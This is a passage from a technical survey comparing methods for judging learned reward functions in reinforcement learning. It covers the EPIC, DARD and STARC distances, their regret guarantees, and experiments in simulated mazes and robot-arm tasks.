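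The distance doesn't depend on the transition rule, so the bound also applies to environments other than the one the data came from, though $K$ must be recalculated for each. This is an advantage over a retraining test, which gives the regret in only one environment.

The guarantee is very loose, though. For a cost that depends only on the current state, the canonical form reduces to γ times the cost of the next state, minus a constant. In the four-state world, EPIC therefore compares the true and learned costs of the states the agent moves to. With all 16 ordered pairs of states equally likely, L1 has a correlation of 0.17 with the true cost and a distance of 0.64 from it. The agent leaves A on the first step with certainty, so $K$ is 16 and the bound is about 1,425, while the actual regret is 8.1. The distance would have to be below 0.004 for the bound to rule out even the worst policy.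 The *STARC* paper similarly criticizes the bound for not being scaled to the range of possible returns.

If the sample contains only the expert's transitions, the distance for L1 is exactly 0. The theorem still holds, but only because no finite $K$ exists. The trained agent moves into X, and the coverage distribution assigns zero probability to transitions into X.

### Two simpler distances

Gleave and colleagues compared EPIC with two alternatives of their own. One, episode return correlation, adds up each reward over a set of trajectories and applies the same Pearson formula to the two lists of returns. It is easy to calculate and works well when every episode starts in the same state. Otherwise shaping can push it to almost any value, because it lowers each return by the potential of the starting state. Suppose episodes begin equally often at P or Q. Giving P a potential of 1,000 in both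 rewards lowers every return from P by 1,000, so the two lists correlate almost perfectly however different the rewards were. Giving P a potential of 1,000 in one reward and −1,000 in the other makes the correlation almost perfectly negative.

The second alternative, nearest point in equivalence class, searches all the shaped and rescaled versions of one reward for the version closest to the other. It then divides by the distance for an all-zero reward, so that the result doesn't depend on the second reward's scale. The distance can change if the two rewards are swapped. In an undiscounted two-state example where the agent never moves, rewards of (0, 2) and (1, 1) are at distance 0.5 in one direction and 1 in the other. The search is also hard in large environments, because a neural network has to represent the potential and gradient descent may stop well short of the best one. In two simulated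 running tasks, the estimates often exceeded the theoretical maximum of 1.

Both problems appeared in a task called PointMass, where the agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach the origin. One reward is 1 near the origin, and another is a shaped version of it, so the correct distance between them is 0. EPIC estimated a distance below 0.001, while episode return correlation gave 0.56 and the nearest-point method gave 0.58.

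In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, return correlation reflected a real similarity in behaviour that EPIC did not. EPIC put every running reward about 0.71 from every backflipping reward, while return correlation gave lower distances when the two rewards favoured the same direction of travel.

### Rewards that agree only while nothing slips

An example on a 3 × 3 grid shows what EPIC can add to a test of behaviour. The Sparse and Dense rewards look unrelated but differ only by shaping and scale, so their EPIC distance is 0. The Path and Cliff rewards have the same best policy as long as every move succeeds, so comparing retrained policies could make them look equivalent when they are not. Their EPIC distance is 0.27, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85. If the agent sometimes slips, their best policies differ. Under Cliff, the agent should take the top row despite its penalty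 of 1, because a slip from the middle row could drop it into a cell with a penalty of 4.

### Four learned rewards in a maze

The main experiment used PointMaze, where a simulated ball must go round a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned four rewards from synthetic data. They learned one by regression on the true reward's values and one from preferences between trajectories. They learned the other two by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a reward to distinguish the expert's behaviour from that of a generator policy while training the generator on that reward. One of the adversarial rewards depended only on the state, and the other on the state and action.

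They measured each reward's distance from the true one on transitions from a random policy, from an expert, and from a mixture that switched between the two with a 5% chance at each timestep. Then they trained new policies on each reward, with nine random seeds, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved, where a policy from the first maze would run straight into the wall. The returns below are averages under the true reward, and values closer to zero are better.

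| Reward | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | EPIC, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, altered maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
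| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Among the four learned rewards, those with a low EPIC distance from the true reward also produced policies with high returns in both mazes. The ranking by EPIC distance was the same for all three coverage distributions, and no reward's distance changed by as much as a factor of two. The two simpler distances were much less stable. By the nearest-point method, the state-only adversarial reward was 96 times as far from the true reward as the preference reward on random transitions, but only twice as far on expert transitions.

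The evidence is weaker than it may look because the four rewards form two widely separated pairs. Within the better pair, EPIC doesn't predict which reward gives the higher return. The regression reward was closer to the true reward, but in the altered maze the preference reward gave a higher return than either of them. A likely explanation is that some rewards are easier to train on than others, which EPIC is designed not to measure.

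The generators trained alongside the adversarial rewards earned −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze, about as good as a policy trained on the true reward, but policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards did badly. Gleave and colleagues infer that each reward was reasonable on the transitions its own generator made and poor on the different ones that a new policy tries. EPIC detected this problem before any retraining because its sample wasn't limited to the generator's behaviour.

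EPIC was also tested with deliberately bad coverage distributions. The worst came from a random policy confined to a tiny square that excluded the goal. There the regression reward, the best of the four, had a distance of 0.71, the same as the state-only adversarial reward and worse than the other adversarial reward at 0.56, so a user who saw only those figures would reject it. On two other distributions, both made mostly of physically impossible transitions, EPIC kept the usual order. On transitions from a policy that heads for the corner opposite the goal, it reversed the order of the two adversarial rewards but still put both much further from the true reward than the other two.

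### The Mirage reward

Gleave and colleagues designed Mirage, the last reward in the table, by hand to make all three distances fail. It is identical to the true reward except near one "mirage" location, where the reward is higher than at the true goal. This location is far from the agent's starting point, on the other side of the wall. A random policy rarely reaches it, and an expert has no reason to go there.

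On random transitions, Mirage is at distance 0.017 from the true reward, closer than any of the learned rewards. On the expert's transitions the distance is 0.00005, no more than the sampling error when the true reward is compared with itself. But an agent trained on Mirage earns −30.4 in the original maze, about as bad as an agent trained on the worst learned reward. L1 fails in the same way.

The mixture's expert steps often take it round the wall, and its random steps then carry it away from the goal. It therefore reaches the mirage often enough to raise the distance to 0.397 and reveal the problem. This is good evidence for sampling broadly, but it doesn't show that such a mixture is broad enough in general, because another mirage could lie somewhere that neither policy, nor any blend of them, is likely to reach. Gleave and colleagues note that any method that treats the reward as a black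 box, including retraining, is informative only about the transitions that occur during the test.

### Transitions that can't happen

EPIC's canonical form averages over next states drawn independently of the current state. In the four-state example, the average for X includes the costs of moving from X to A, B and G, although an agent in X can never leave. This isn't a problem for a hand-written cost, because its formula gives a value for every pair of states. But a learned reward is trained without data on such moves, so its values for them may be arbitrary.

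In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) give a home robot teleporting across a room as an example of an impossible transition. Gleave and colleagues had included such transitions on purpose, because a move that is impossible in training may be possible after deployment. The value of including them depends on whether the environment will change and whether the learned reward is meaningful outside its data.

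The dynamics-aware reward distance, DARD, replaces the independent draws with a transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

Now $S'$ is a state the agent could reach from $s$, and $S''$ is one it could reach from $s'$. Shaping cancels as before, and the final step is the same Pearson distance. The last term still pairs states that may not be connected, because $S''$ follows from $s'$, not from $S'$. For the move from A to B in the four-state world, this term includes a jump from X to G. But in a physical environment, both states are near the original transition, so the mismatch is usually small.

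### Tests with moving balls and a robot arm

Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances in Bouncing Balls, where an agent navigates to a goal among moving obstacles, and in Reacher, where a simulated robot arm has to touch a target. The true reward was the reference. One of the alternatives was a shaped version of it. Another, the "noisy" reward, matched the shaped version on possible transitions and returned random noise on impossible ones. They also fitted rewards by regression, once on ordinary transitions and once on shuffled data that included impossible transitions, and learned one more from preferences. These are the distances on transitions from a random policy:

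| Reward | Balls: EPIC | Balls: DARD | Balls: return | Arm: EPIC | Arm: DARD | Arm: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Noisy | 0.642 | 0 | 12.2 | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Regression, shuffled data | 0.014 | 0.012 | 11.9 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 80.4 |
| Regression | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

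The ordinary regression reward trained good agents in both environments, but its EPIC distance in Bouncing Balls was 0.690, close to that expected of an unrelated reward. Training the reward on shuffled data reduced the distance to 0.014, so the impossible transitions had caused the high value. In Reacher, EPIC wrongly ranked the preference reward as slightly closer to the true reward than the regression reward was, although agents trained on the preference reward earned less than half as much.

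DARD ranked the learned rewards correctly in both environments, but its distances are hard to compare between them. In Bouncing Balls, a policy trained on a learned reward at a distance of 0.110 earned a higher return than one trained on the true reward. In Reacher, a learned reward at a distance of 0.064 led to a 60% loss of return. A cut-off for an acceptable DARD distance in one environment would therefore not work in the other.

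The Bouncing Balls comparison also put EPIC at a disadvantage, because Wulfe and colleagues chose input features that would be unreliable on impossible transitions, including the squared distance between an obstacle's old and new positions. The Reacher result is more persuasive because the network in that test received the raw states and action.

A wider test used 128 Reacher rewards, generated by randomly weighting the reward's three components: distance to the target, size of the action and a bonus for arriving. Low DARD distance generally went with high return. Some rewards had a low distance but also a low return, apparently because they consisted almost entirely of the arrival bonus and the agent needed more training to find it.

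### What DARD gives up

DARD assumes that the environment will behave the same way after deployment as it does now. It puts the noisy reward at distance 0 from the true reward because the noise affects only impossible transitions. If the environment changed and some of those transitions became possible, an agent trained on the noisy reward would be pursuing random numbers, and only EPIC would have shown beforehand that the two rewards differed.

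An inaccurate transition model can also hide a real difference between rewards, though it can't make equivalent rewards look different, because shaping cancels under any model. Wulfe and colleagues describe a driving model that never predicts collisions because its training data contain so few. Two rewards that differ only on collisions could then look the same, unless the sampled transitions include collisions. In their experiments, learned models mostly gave nearly the same distances as accurate ones. The exception was Reacher with expert transitions, where the learned model overestimated how far the arm would move near the target, and the distance for the regression reward fell from 0.184 with the accurate model to 0.143 with the learned one.

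A more basic weakness is that DARD compares each transition only with nearby ones. For a cost that depends only on the current state, DARD's canonical form is γ times the difference between the cost of the next state and the average cost of the states the agent could have moved to. Under the true cost of the four-state world, that difference is always zero, because B and X cost the same and A is the only state with a choice. The correlation is then undefined, so DARD can't compare L1 with the true cost, even though the total costs of the two routes differ by 8.1.

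Wulfe and colleagues found a milder version of this in PointMaze, where the reward barely changes over one short timestep and noise in the learned reward is much larger than those changes. On random transitions, the DARD distance between a reward learned by regression and the true reward was 0.195, while the EPIC distance was 0.015. Making the timestep five times as long cut the DARD distance to 0.016. They had already lengthened Reacher's timestep and added the arrival bonus for the same reason, so DARD's good results there come from an environment adapted to suit it.

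### When only some rewards are known

Both distances assume that the user can look up the reward of any transition. Sometimes the user has only a data set of transitions with their rewards, and most of the transitions in the averages are missing from it. For example, an agent that moves one cell at a time on a 10 × 10 grid makes fewer than 400 distinct transitions, but EPIC would average over at least 10,000.

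Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, measured the effect of missing transitions in an eight-state example. They gave every transition the same reward, added shaping with random potentials, and calculated the canonical reward of one transition 1,000 times. The result should always be 0, and it was when all the transitions were present. With a third of them missing, the results had a standard deviation of 2.84, and with 77% missing, 7.36. The usual formula divides by the number of transitions it expects, so missing ones count as zeros and the shaping no longer cancels. Their alternative adds terms to the canonical form so that most averages run over transitions likely to be in the data. This change matters less for a neural-network reward, which returns a number for any input, though that number may be unreliable.

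### Later uses

Yu and colleagues recommend these distances for offline evaluation, when a data set with true rewards exists and training a policy would take substantial resources. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses EPIC to score learned rewards against the true ones. Nyanhongo and colleagues use distances between learned rewards to identify which agent produced a given set of behaviour. Wulfe and colleagues propose that whenever engineers retrain a deployed system's reward on new data, they measure its distance from the previous version and inspect any large change before release.

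*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tracks rewards that a language model writes as code and revises after seeing how the trained agents behave. On ten simulated robot-arm tasks, three such methods produced rewards at a distance of about 0.2 from the benchmark's own reward, and a fourth about 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Five rounds of revision improved the agents but brought the rewards no closer. The rank correlation between distance and the agents' scores was −0.08, and +0.08 on a second set of tasks. This result is much less encouraging than the one from PointMaze. However, the rewards covered a narrower range of distances, and the transitions came only from a competent policy, so an error like Mirage's would not have shown up.

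In *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations*, Kim, Heo and colleagues (2025) trained a reward to minimise its EPIC distance from the true reward. Their method, REDS, learns from videos of a robot task split into stages, such as picking up a table leg, inserting it and screwing it in, and uses the number of the current stage as the true reward. Since both rewards depend only on the state the robot has reached, the canonical form subtracts a constant from each, and minimising EPIC distance amounts to maximising the ordinary correlation between them.

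A reward trained with that loss alone gives the robot no sign of progress within a stage, because it copies a stage number that doesn't change until the stage is finished. Kim and colleagues found that such a reward could also overfit. The researchers added a term that makes the reward rise over the course of each expert video, and another that helps the network recognise the current stage. They also retrained the reward on failed attempts by agents that had used an earlier version of it.

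On a real furniture-assembly task, the trained REDS reward had an EPIC distance of 0.07 from the stage numbers on new data, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for the rewards from three other methods. After 150 practice episodes with the REDS reward, the robot's average rose from 1.1 completed stages to 2.45, while two competing rewards raised it by at most 0.15. In simulation, agents did worse when plain regression on the stage numbers replaced the EPIC loss. On four simulated tasks, however, the EPIC distance between the REDS reward and the hand-written reward was 0.47 to 0.54, which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.4 to 0.6. Agents trained on the REDS reward still learned all four tasks to some degree, and on one of them, pushing an object to a target, they outperformed agents trained on the hand-written reward.

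## Can one distance be both necessary and sufficient for low regret?

An ideal distance between rewards would be small exactly when it is safe to train on the learned reward. EPIC and DARD distances can be tiny even when the trained agent does as badly as possible, and well above zero even when two rewards rank all policies the same way. Skalse and colleagues designed STARC (standardised reward comparison) metrics to avoid both faults. They prove that a STARC distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst possible loss. However, the bounds contain constants that depend on the environment, so you can't tell from the theorems alone how small a distance has to be for training to be safe.

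### Canonicalise, normalise, measure

A STARC metric compares two reward functions by reducing each to a canonical form, dividing that form by its size, and measuring the distance between the results. The canonical form must remove both potential shaping and redistribution over next states, whereas those used by EPIC and DARD remove only shaping.

The most practical canonical form is value-adjusted levelling. Choose any fixed policy π, such as one that acts at random, and let $V^\pi(s)$ be its expected return from state $s$ under the reward $R$. Then

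$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big] - V^\pi(s)$$

This is how much the agent gains by taking action $a$ once and then following π, compared with following π from the start. Averaging over $s'$ removes redistribution. Shaping lowers $V^\pi(s)$ by the potential of $s$ in every state, which cancels the terms it added to the reward.

Dividing by a norm, which is a measure of overall size, removes differences of scale. With the ordinary Euclidean norm, the distance is

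$$d(r,\hat r) = \frac12\left\lVert \frac{c(r)}{\lVert c(r)\rVert} - \frac{c(\hat r)}{\lVert c(\hat r)\rVert}\right\rVert$$

and runs from 0 to 1. (The factor of ½ is optional.) If the canonical form is zero everywhere, all policies are equally good and the division step leaves it at zero.

In the four-state world, A is the only state with a choice, so the canonical cost is zero everywhere else. If π is a random policy, the value of A is the average of the two routes' total costs.

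| | True cost | Shaped cost | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total, route through B | 1.9 | −8.1 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Total, route into X | 10 | 0 | 8.4 | −8 |
| Value of A | 5.95 | −4.05 | 6.15 | −3.05 |
| Canonical cost, A to B | −4.05 | −4.05 | −2.25 | 4.95 |
| Canonical cost, A to X | 4.05 | 4.05 | 2.25 | −4.95 |
| Distance from the true cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The distance is 0 for both costs that lead the agent to the goal and 1 for L1, which sends it to X. L1's EPIC distance was 0.64, and DARD could not compare L1 with the true cost. Because the world is so simple, the distance can only be 0 (the best score), 1 (the worst), or 0.5 when the two routes tie under the learned cost.

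Nyanhongo and colleagues object that estimating $V^\pi$ is an iterative calculation that can take about as much computation as the policy training it is meant to replace. The objection seems strongest for large environments, where a neural network has to learn $V^\pi$ separately for each reward. But π never has to improve, so the comparison doesn't depend on an agent finding a good policy. The calculation also requires only the ability to sample from the transition rule, not a formula for it.

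### Sound and complete

Both guarantees concern an agent that switches from a policy $\pi_1$ to a policy $\pi_2$ because the learned reward rates $\pi_2$ at least as highly. They measure the true return lost by the switch against the range of true returns, which is the gap between the best and worst policies:

$$\text{range}(r) = \max_\pi J(\pi,r) - \min_\pi J(\pi,r)$$

A distance is sound if there is a constant $U$ such that, for all pairs of rewards and all such switches,

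$$J(\pi_1,r) - J(\pi_2,r) \le U\cdot\text{range}(r)\cdot d(r,\hat r)$$

So a small distance is sufficient for a small loss. A distance is complete if there is a positive constant $L$ such that, for every pair of rewards, at least one such switch loses

$$J(\pi_1,r) - J(\pi_2,r) \ge L\cdot\text{range}(r)\cdot d(r,\hat r)$$

(A further condition covers rewards under which all policies are equally good.) Completeness makes a small distance necessary for low regret, because when the distance is large, there is always a change of policy that is acceptable under the learned reward but harmful under the true one.

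Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC metric is both sound and complete in any environment with finitely many states and actions. The proof of soundness applies the earlier bound of $2e/(1-\gamma)$ to the two normalised rewards, where $e$ is the largest difference between them. Undoing the normalisation multiplies the loss by the size of the canonical true reward. The proof then shows that this size is at most a constant times the range of returns. The canonical form discards everything that doesn't affect the comparison of policies, so a canonical reward whose returns have a range of zero must be zero everywhere. The range is therefore a norm on canonical rewards, and in a finite environment any norm is at most a constant times any other.

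The proof of completeness is geometric. A policy's occupancy over transitions gives the coordinates of a point, and each reward defines the direction in which return rises fastest. The points for all possible policies form a solid shape with flat faces, which contains a small ball. The angle between two rewards' directions is at least proportional to the distance between the rewards. Two policies at opposite ends of a line across the ball can therefore have the same return under the learned reward, while their true returns differ by an amount that grows with the angle.

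Uniqueness follows in two lines. Suppose $d_1$ and $d_2$ are both sound and complete, with constants $U_1, L_1$ and $U_2, L_2$. The worst loss, as a share of the range, is at least $L_1 d_1$ and at most $U_2 d_2$, so

$$d_1 \le \frac{U_2}{L_1}\,d_2$$

and the same argument with the roles swapped bounds $d_2$ by a multiple of $d_1$. Any distance with both guarantees is therefore a STARC metric up to constant factors. Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to improve on STARC substantially. This is right about the form of the guarantee, but constant factors can matter a lot in practice, and two distances related in this way can still rank a set of learned rewards differently.

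### Why EPIC can be tiny when the agent does its worst

Gleave and colleagues proved a regret bound for EPIC, but EPIC can still be called unsound because soundness measures regret on a different scale. Their bound is proportional to the size of the true reward's individual values, which can be huge even if nothing the agent does makes much difference to its return.

Suppose a robot starts in the left or right room with equal probability. At every timestep it presses one of two buttons, and either button sends it to the left or right room, again with equal probability. The true reward is 100 for entering the left room and −100 for entering the right one, plus 1 for pressing the first button or minus 1 for pressing the second. The learned reward is the same except that it favours the second button. The robot can't influence which room it enters, so only its choice of button affects its expected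 reward, and training on the learned reward produces the worst possible policy under the true reward.

EPIC doesn't remove the room rewards, because they are not potential shaping. They dominate the correlation, which is 0.9998, so the EPIC distance is only 0.01. Raising the room rewards to ±10,000 lowers the distance to 0.0001 without changing the behaviour. The regret bound still holds, and it equals 32/(1 − γ) in both cases because the size of the reward grows as fast as the distance shrinks. The actual regret is 2/(1 − γ), which is the whole range of returns. Value-adjusted levelling averages the room rewards away and gives a STARC distance of 1.

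Skalse and colleagues argue that it is better to measure a loss relative to the range, because its size is hard to interpret without knowing how large it could have been. That seems right when the scale of the true reward is arbitrary, as it usually is for rewards learned from preferences. If the reward is in meaningful units, such as dollars, losing the whole of a tiny range may not matter, and a bound in those units is more useful.

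EPIC isn't complete either. Suppose taking one action in one state gives a reward of 1 if it leads to state P and 0.1 if it leads to state Q, and every other reward is zero. Swapping the 1 and the 0.1 never changes the order of policies under any transition rule, because the only source of reward is still that action, and its expected reward is still positive if it can lead to P or Q. Yet the EPIC distance between the two reward functions is positive.

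Wulfe and colleagues gave no regret bound for DARD, and Skalse and colleagues leave open whether one exists. The button example shows that DARD can't be sound in their sense, since its canonical form also keeps the room rewards and gives the same distance of 0.01. Skalse and colleagues' own criticisms are that the canonical form isn't generally a shaped version of the original reward, so it may rank policies differently, and that applying it a second time can change the result again.

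They also prove that DARD is not complete, using an example in which the agent cycles through three states in a fixed order whatever action it takes. Two rewards are zero on every possible transition and differ only on impossible ones, yet their DARD distance is positive. The counterexample is less damaging than it looks because it relies on a coverage distribution that includes impossible transitions, while Wulfe and colleagues sampled from policies running in the environment. On the cycle's possible transitions, both canonical rewards are zero and DARD is undefined. The criticism is stronger where actions lead to different states, as in the four-state world, where DARD's averages included a jump from X to G.

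### One environment or all of them

EPIC's weaknesses come partly from the more ambitious aim of covering every transition rule with one measurement. Gleave and colleagues point out that such a distance can't also guarantee a minimum regret. Suppose the deployment environment moves to a random state whatever action the agent takes. If rewards depend only on the state, every policy then has the same expected return, so regret is zero however much the two rewards differ.

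This doesn't contradict the completeness theorem, because a STARC distance depends on the environment. In the random environment, value-adjusted levelling turns every reward that depends only on the state into zero, so all such rewards are at distance 0 from each other. But a STARC distance therefore has to be recalculated whenever the transition rule or discount factor changes. In the button example, if a new floor plan let the robot choose its room, the room rewards would be decisive. The true and learned rewards match on them, so EPIC's distance of 0.01 would be a much better guide than the STARC distance of 1 calculated for the old floor plan.

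Skalse and colleagues regard the STARC distance's dependence on the environment's transitions as a minor limitation, since one can use the transitions of whichever environment the agent will act in. That works when engineers know which environment that is and can simulate it. For a household robot that will work in thousands of homes, it seems sensible to calculate the distance in several simulated homes and look at the largest result.

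### Tests in random environments

To test whether the theory leads to better predictions, Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.95. They compared 49,152 pairs of rewards using 223 measures, one of which was regret. Each of the others combined one of six canonicalisation options (including no canonicalisation) with one of several norms for the division step and one of several for the final distance.

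For each pair, they found the best policy under each reward, calculated what share of the range it lost under the other reward, and averaged the two losses. The table shows how strongly the distances correlated with this regret. The last two columns cover every version that included the division step.

| Canonical form | Euclidean norm for both steps | Best choice of norms | Worst choice of norms |
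|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.633 | −0.048 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.830 | 0.052 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.861 | 0.095 |
| Value-adjusted, shaping only | 0.782 | 0.876 | −0.044 |
| Value-adjusted levelling (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.707 |

STARC clearly outperforms EPIC and DARD when all three use the Euclidean norm, as EPIC and DARD originally did. Its lead over DARD almost disappears when each method uses its best norms. STARC's best norm, the sum of absolute values, raises its correlation from 0.856 to 0.873. The highest correlation, 0.876, comes from a measure that removes only shaping and so isn't a STARC metric.

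STARC's more convincing advantage is that it never did badly. The very low scores in the last column come from versions that scale a reward by its values on possible transitions but compare values on all transitions, including impossible ones. Value-adjusted levelling avoids this problem because it averages over the next states that can occur. Without the division step, however, even value-adjusted levelling had a correlation with regret of at most 0.17. All STARC metrics are equivalent up to constant factors, but their correlations ranged from 0.707 to 0.873, so the choice of norm matters in practice.

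The environments probably favoured STARC. Every combination of state, action and next state started with its own random reward, and an action could lead to only about five of the 32 states. Much of the difference between two rewards therefore came from redistribution or impossible transitions, which value-adjusted levelling ignores. In tasks where the reward depends mainly on the current state, redistribution would matter less. The sample is also less varied than 49,152 independent pairs would be, since it consists of 3,072 random pairs with 16 comparisons each, made by moving one reward step by step towards the other.

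### A distance of zero that came out as 0.9

Calculating the distance exactly is practical only in small environments. Skalse and colleagues also tried a sampled version in Reacher, the robot-arm task with continuous states and actions that Wulfe and colleagues used. They used a neural network to estimate the value of a random policy under each reward. They left out the factor of ½, so the distance runs from 0 to 2, and unrelated rewards are about 1.41 apart.

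| Reward compared with the true one | Expected distance | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The true reward with random shaping | 0 | 0.90 |
| The true reward plus a smaller second target | low | 1.26 |
| A random reward | about 1.41 | 1.38 |
| The true reward with its sign flipped | 2 | 1.71 |

The estimated distances are in the correct order but far from their true values. An equivalent reward got 0.90 instead of 0, which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.6. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the calculation adds up absolute differences, so noise always counts as a positive distance. That explains the inflated estimates, but not why the estimate for the opposite reward was below 2. Independent errors in the two estimated value functions may explain both, because they weaken any correlation, positive or negative, and so pull every distance towards 1.41, the distance at zero correlation.

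Rejecting every reward with an estimated distance above 0.5 would have ruled out a perfect one in this experiment. A simple precaution is to include a shaped copy of the true reward, as this experiment did, because its estimated distance shows how much of the other estimates could be noise. Even a precise estimate would have no proven link to regret in Reacher, because the theorems assume finitely many states and actions.

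### Choosing a threshold

Suppose an engineer wants to be sure that switching to a policy that scores at least as high under the learned reward never loses more than 5% of the range of true returns. Soundness guarantees this if the distance is below 0.05/$U$. But the theorem proves only that $U$ exists, not how large it is. Its value depends on the transition rule, the discount factor and the norms, so a threshold that works in one environment can be too loose or too strict in another.

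In a single environment, one distance threshold can be both necessary and sufficient for low regret. With value-adjusted levelling, however, two learned rewards at the same distance can lead to very different losses. Suppose an agent starts in a main room 99.9% of the time and in a side room otherwise. Each room has a good door worth 1 and a bad door worth −1, and the episode ends after the agent chooses one. One learned reward swaps the values of the doors in the main room, and another swaps them in the side room. Value-adjusted levelling gives the two rooms equal weight, so both learned rewards are 0.71 from the true one. The worst switch loses 100% of the range under the first learned reward and 0.2% under the second. Weighting the norm by how often the agent visits each room would separate the two rewards and still give a STARC metric. In most environments, though, those visits depend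 on the policy, which brings back the problem of choosing a coverage distribution.

The guarantee also covers policies that no competent optimiser would choose. In the world with a fifth state, Y, the learned cost raised the total cost of going to Y from 5.5 to 46. This leaves the best route unchanged, yet the learned cost's STARC distance from the true cost is 0.67. The worst switch starts from a policy that takes the route through B 81% of the time and goes to Y otherwise. That policy has a true cost of 2.6, but under the learned cost it is slightly worse than always going to X, so switching to X loses 92% of the range. For an agent sure to find the optimum, a threshold on this distance would reject a usable reward. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regret is strict and that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances.

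Thresholds on a STARC distance have proved useful in theoretical work, where the distance doesn't have to be estimated from samples. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask how wrong a learner's model of the expert can be before the recovered reward is more than a distance ε from the true one. If the expert chooses with some randomness in exactly the way the learner assumes, unlimited demonstrations bring the distance to 0. But Skalse and Abate find that even a very slightly wrong model of the expert can make it very large.

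An engineer who knows an upper limit on the distance can also use it to decide when to stop training. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use another STARC metric, the angle between two rewards after removing the parts that don't affect how policies compare. In 19.3% of their experiments in small simulated environments, the true return rose at first and then fell as the agent optimised the learned reward harder. Early in training, a policy can usually move almost straight in the direction the learned reward favours. Later it reaches the edge of what is possible in the environment and has to move along that edge, which can raise the learned return while lowering the true one.

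If the true reward is within an angle θ of the learned one, changing the agent's occupancy in any direction within 90° − θ of the learned reward can't reduce the true return. With θ = 30°, the agent can keep training as long as each change gains at least half as much learned return as a change of the same size directly along the learned reward. A larger θ makes the agent stop sooner, and at 90° no move is certain to increase the true return. Applying this rule doesn't require the unknown constants $U$ and $L$, but it does require a reliable upper limit on the angle. Without access to the true reward, that limit has to come from assumptions about how the learned reward went wrong.

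## What do returns, rankings and retrained policies show?

Another way to judge a learned reward is by the behaviour it favours. Researchers find the best policy under it, check how it ranks trajectories or policies of known quality, or train a new agent on it. These tests are closer to what an engineer wants to know than a distance between rewards is. But they usually cover a limited range of behaviour in one environment, and a wrong reward can do well there.

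### The loss from following the learned reward

Inverse learning error and expected value difference both start from $\hat\pi$, the best policy under the learned reward. Write $V^\pi(s)$ for the true return that a policy π can expect from state $s$. Inverse learning error is the overall size of the gap between the best policy's values and those of $\hat\pi$:

$$\text{ILE} = \big\lVert V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi}\big\rVert_p$$

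With $p = 1$, it is the sum of the losses from every state. Expected value difference counts only the states where episodes begin, weighted by how often they do:

$$\text{EVD} = \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[V^{\pi^*}(s_0) - V^{\hat\pi}(s_0)\big]$$

This is regret under another name.

In the four-state world, an agent trained on L1 loses 8.1 when it starts in A and nothing when it starts in the other states, where it has no choice, so both measures equal 8.1. If every episode began in B, the expected value difference would be 0, but the inverse learning error would still be 8.1. The inverse learning error also grows with the number of states because it sums the loss over all of them, so a loss of 0.1 from each of 100 states gives an error of 10.

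Both measures require the true reward and a reliable way to find the best policy, so they suit small simulated environments. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) used expected value difference on a 32 × 32 grid scattered with coloured objects. The true reward was positive near objects of two particular colours, negative near the first colour alone, and zero elsewhere. A method can fit demonstrations on one such grid by rewarding the wrong features, so the paper also measured the difference on four new grids with the objects moved. With 16 or more demonstrations, the rewards its method learned led to policies about as good as those from the true reward, and they carried over well to the new grids. The true reward isn't a weighted sum of the features, so methods that could only learn such sums did worse.

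Both measures can be zero even when the learned reward is wrong. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) point out in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that optimising different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. In the world with a fifth state, Y, both measures are zero for the learned cost of 5 per step in Y because that cost leaves the best route unchanged. A reward of zero everywhere can also give zero loss by luck, depending on how the planning program breaks ties. In the four-state world, the loss is 0 if the program picks B and 8.1 if it picks X.

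### From the best action to every value

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, use a graded set of measures, from matching the best action up to matching every value. They study a predictor that observes the choices, but not the rewards, of someone who is still learning what they like, such as a viewer trying different kinds of film. The predictor revises its estimate after each choice.

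Best-response distance is the true reward lost by taking the action with the highest estimated reward. A stricter measure converts both rewards into Boltzmann policies, which choose each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta R)$, and calculates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them. This divergence is zero when the policies are identical and grows as they differ more. The strictest measures compare the rewards directly, for example by taking their largest difference.

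Suppose there is a single decision with three actions, truly worth 1, 0.9 and 0, and β = 1.

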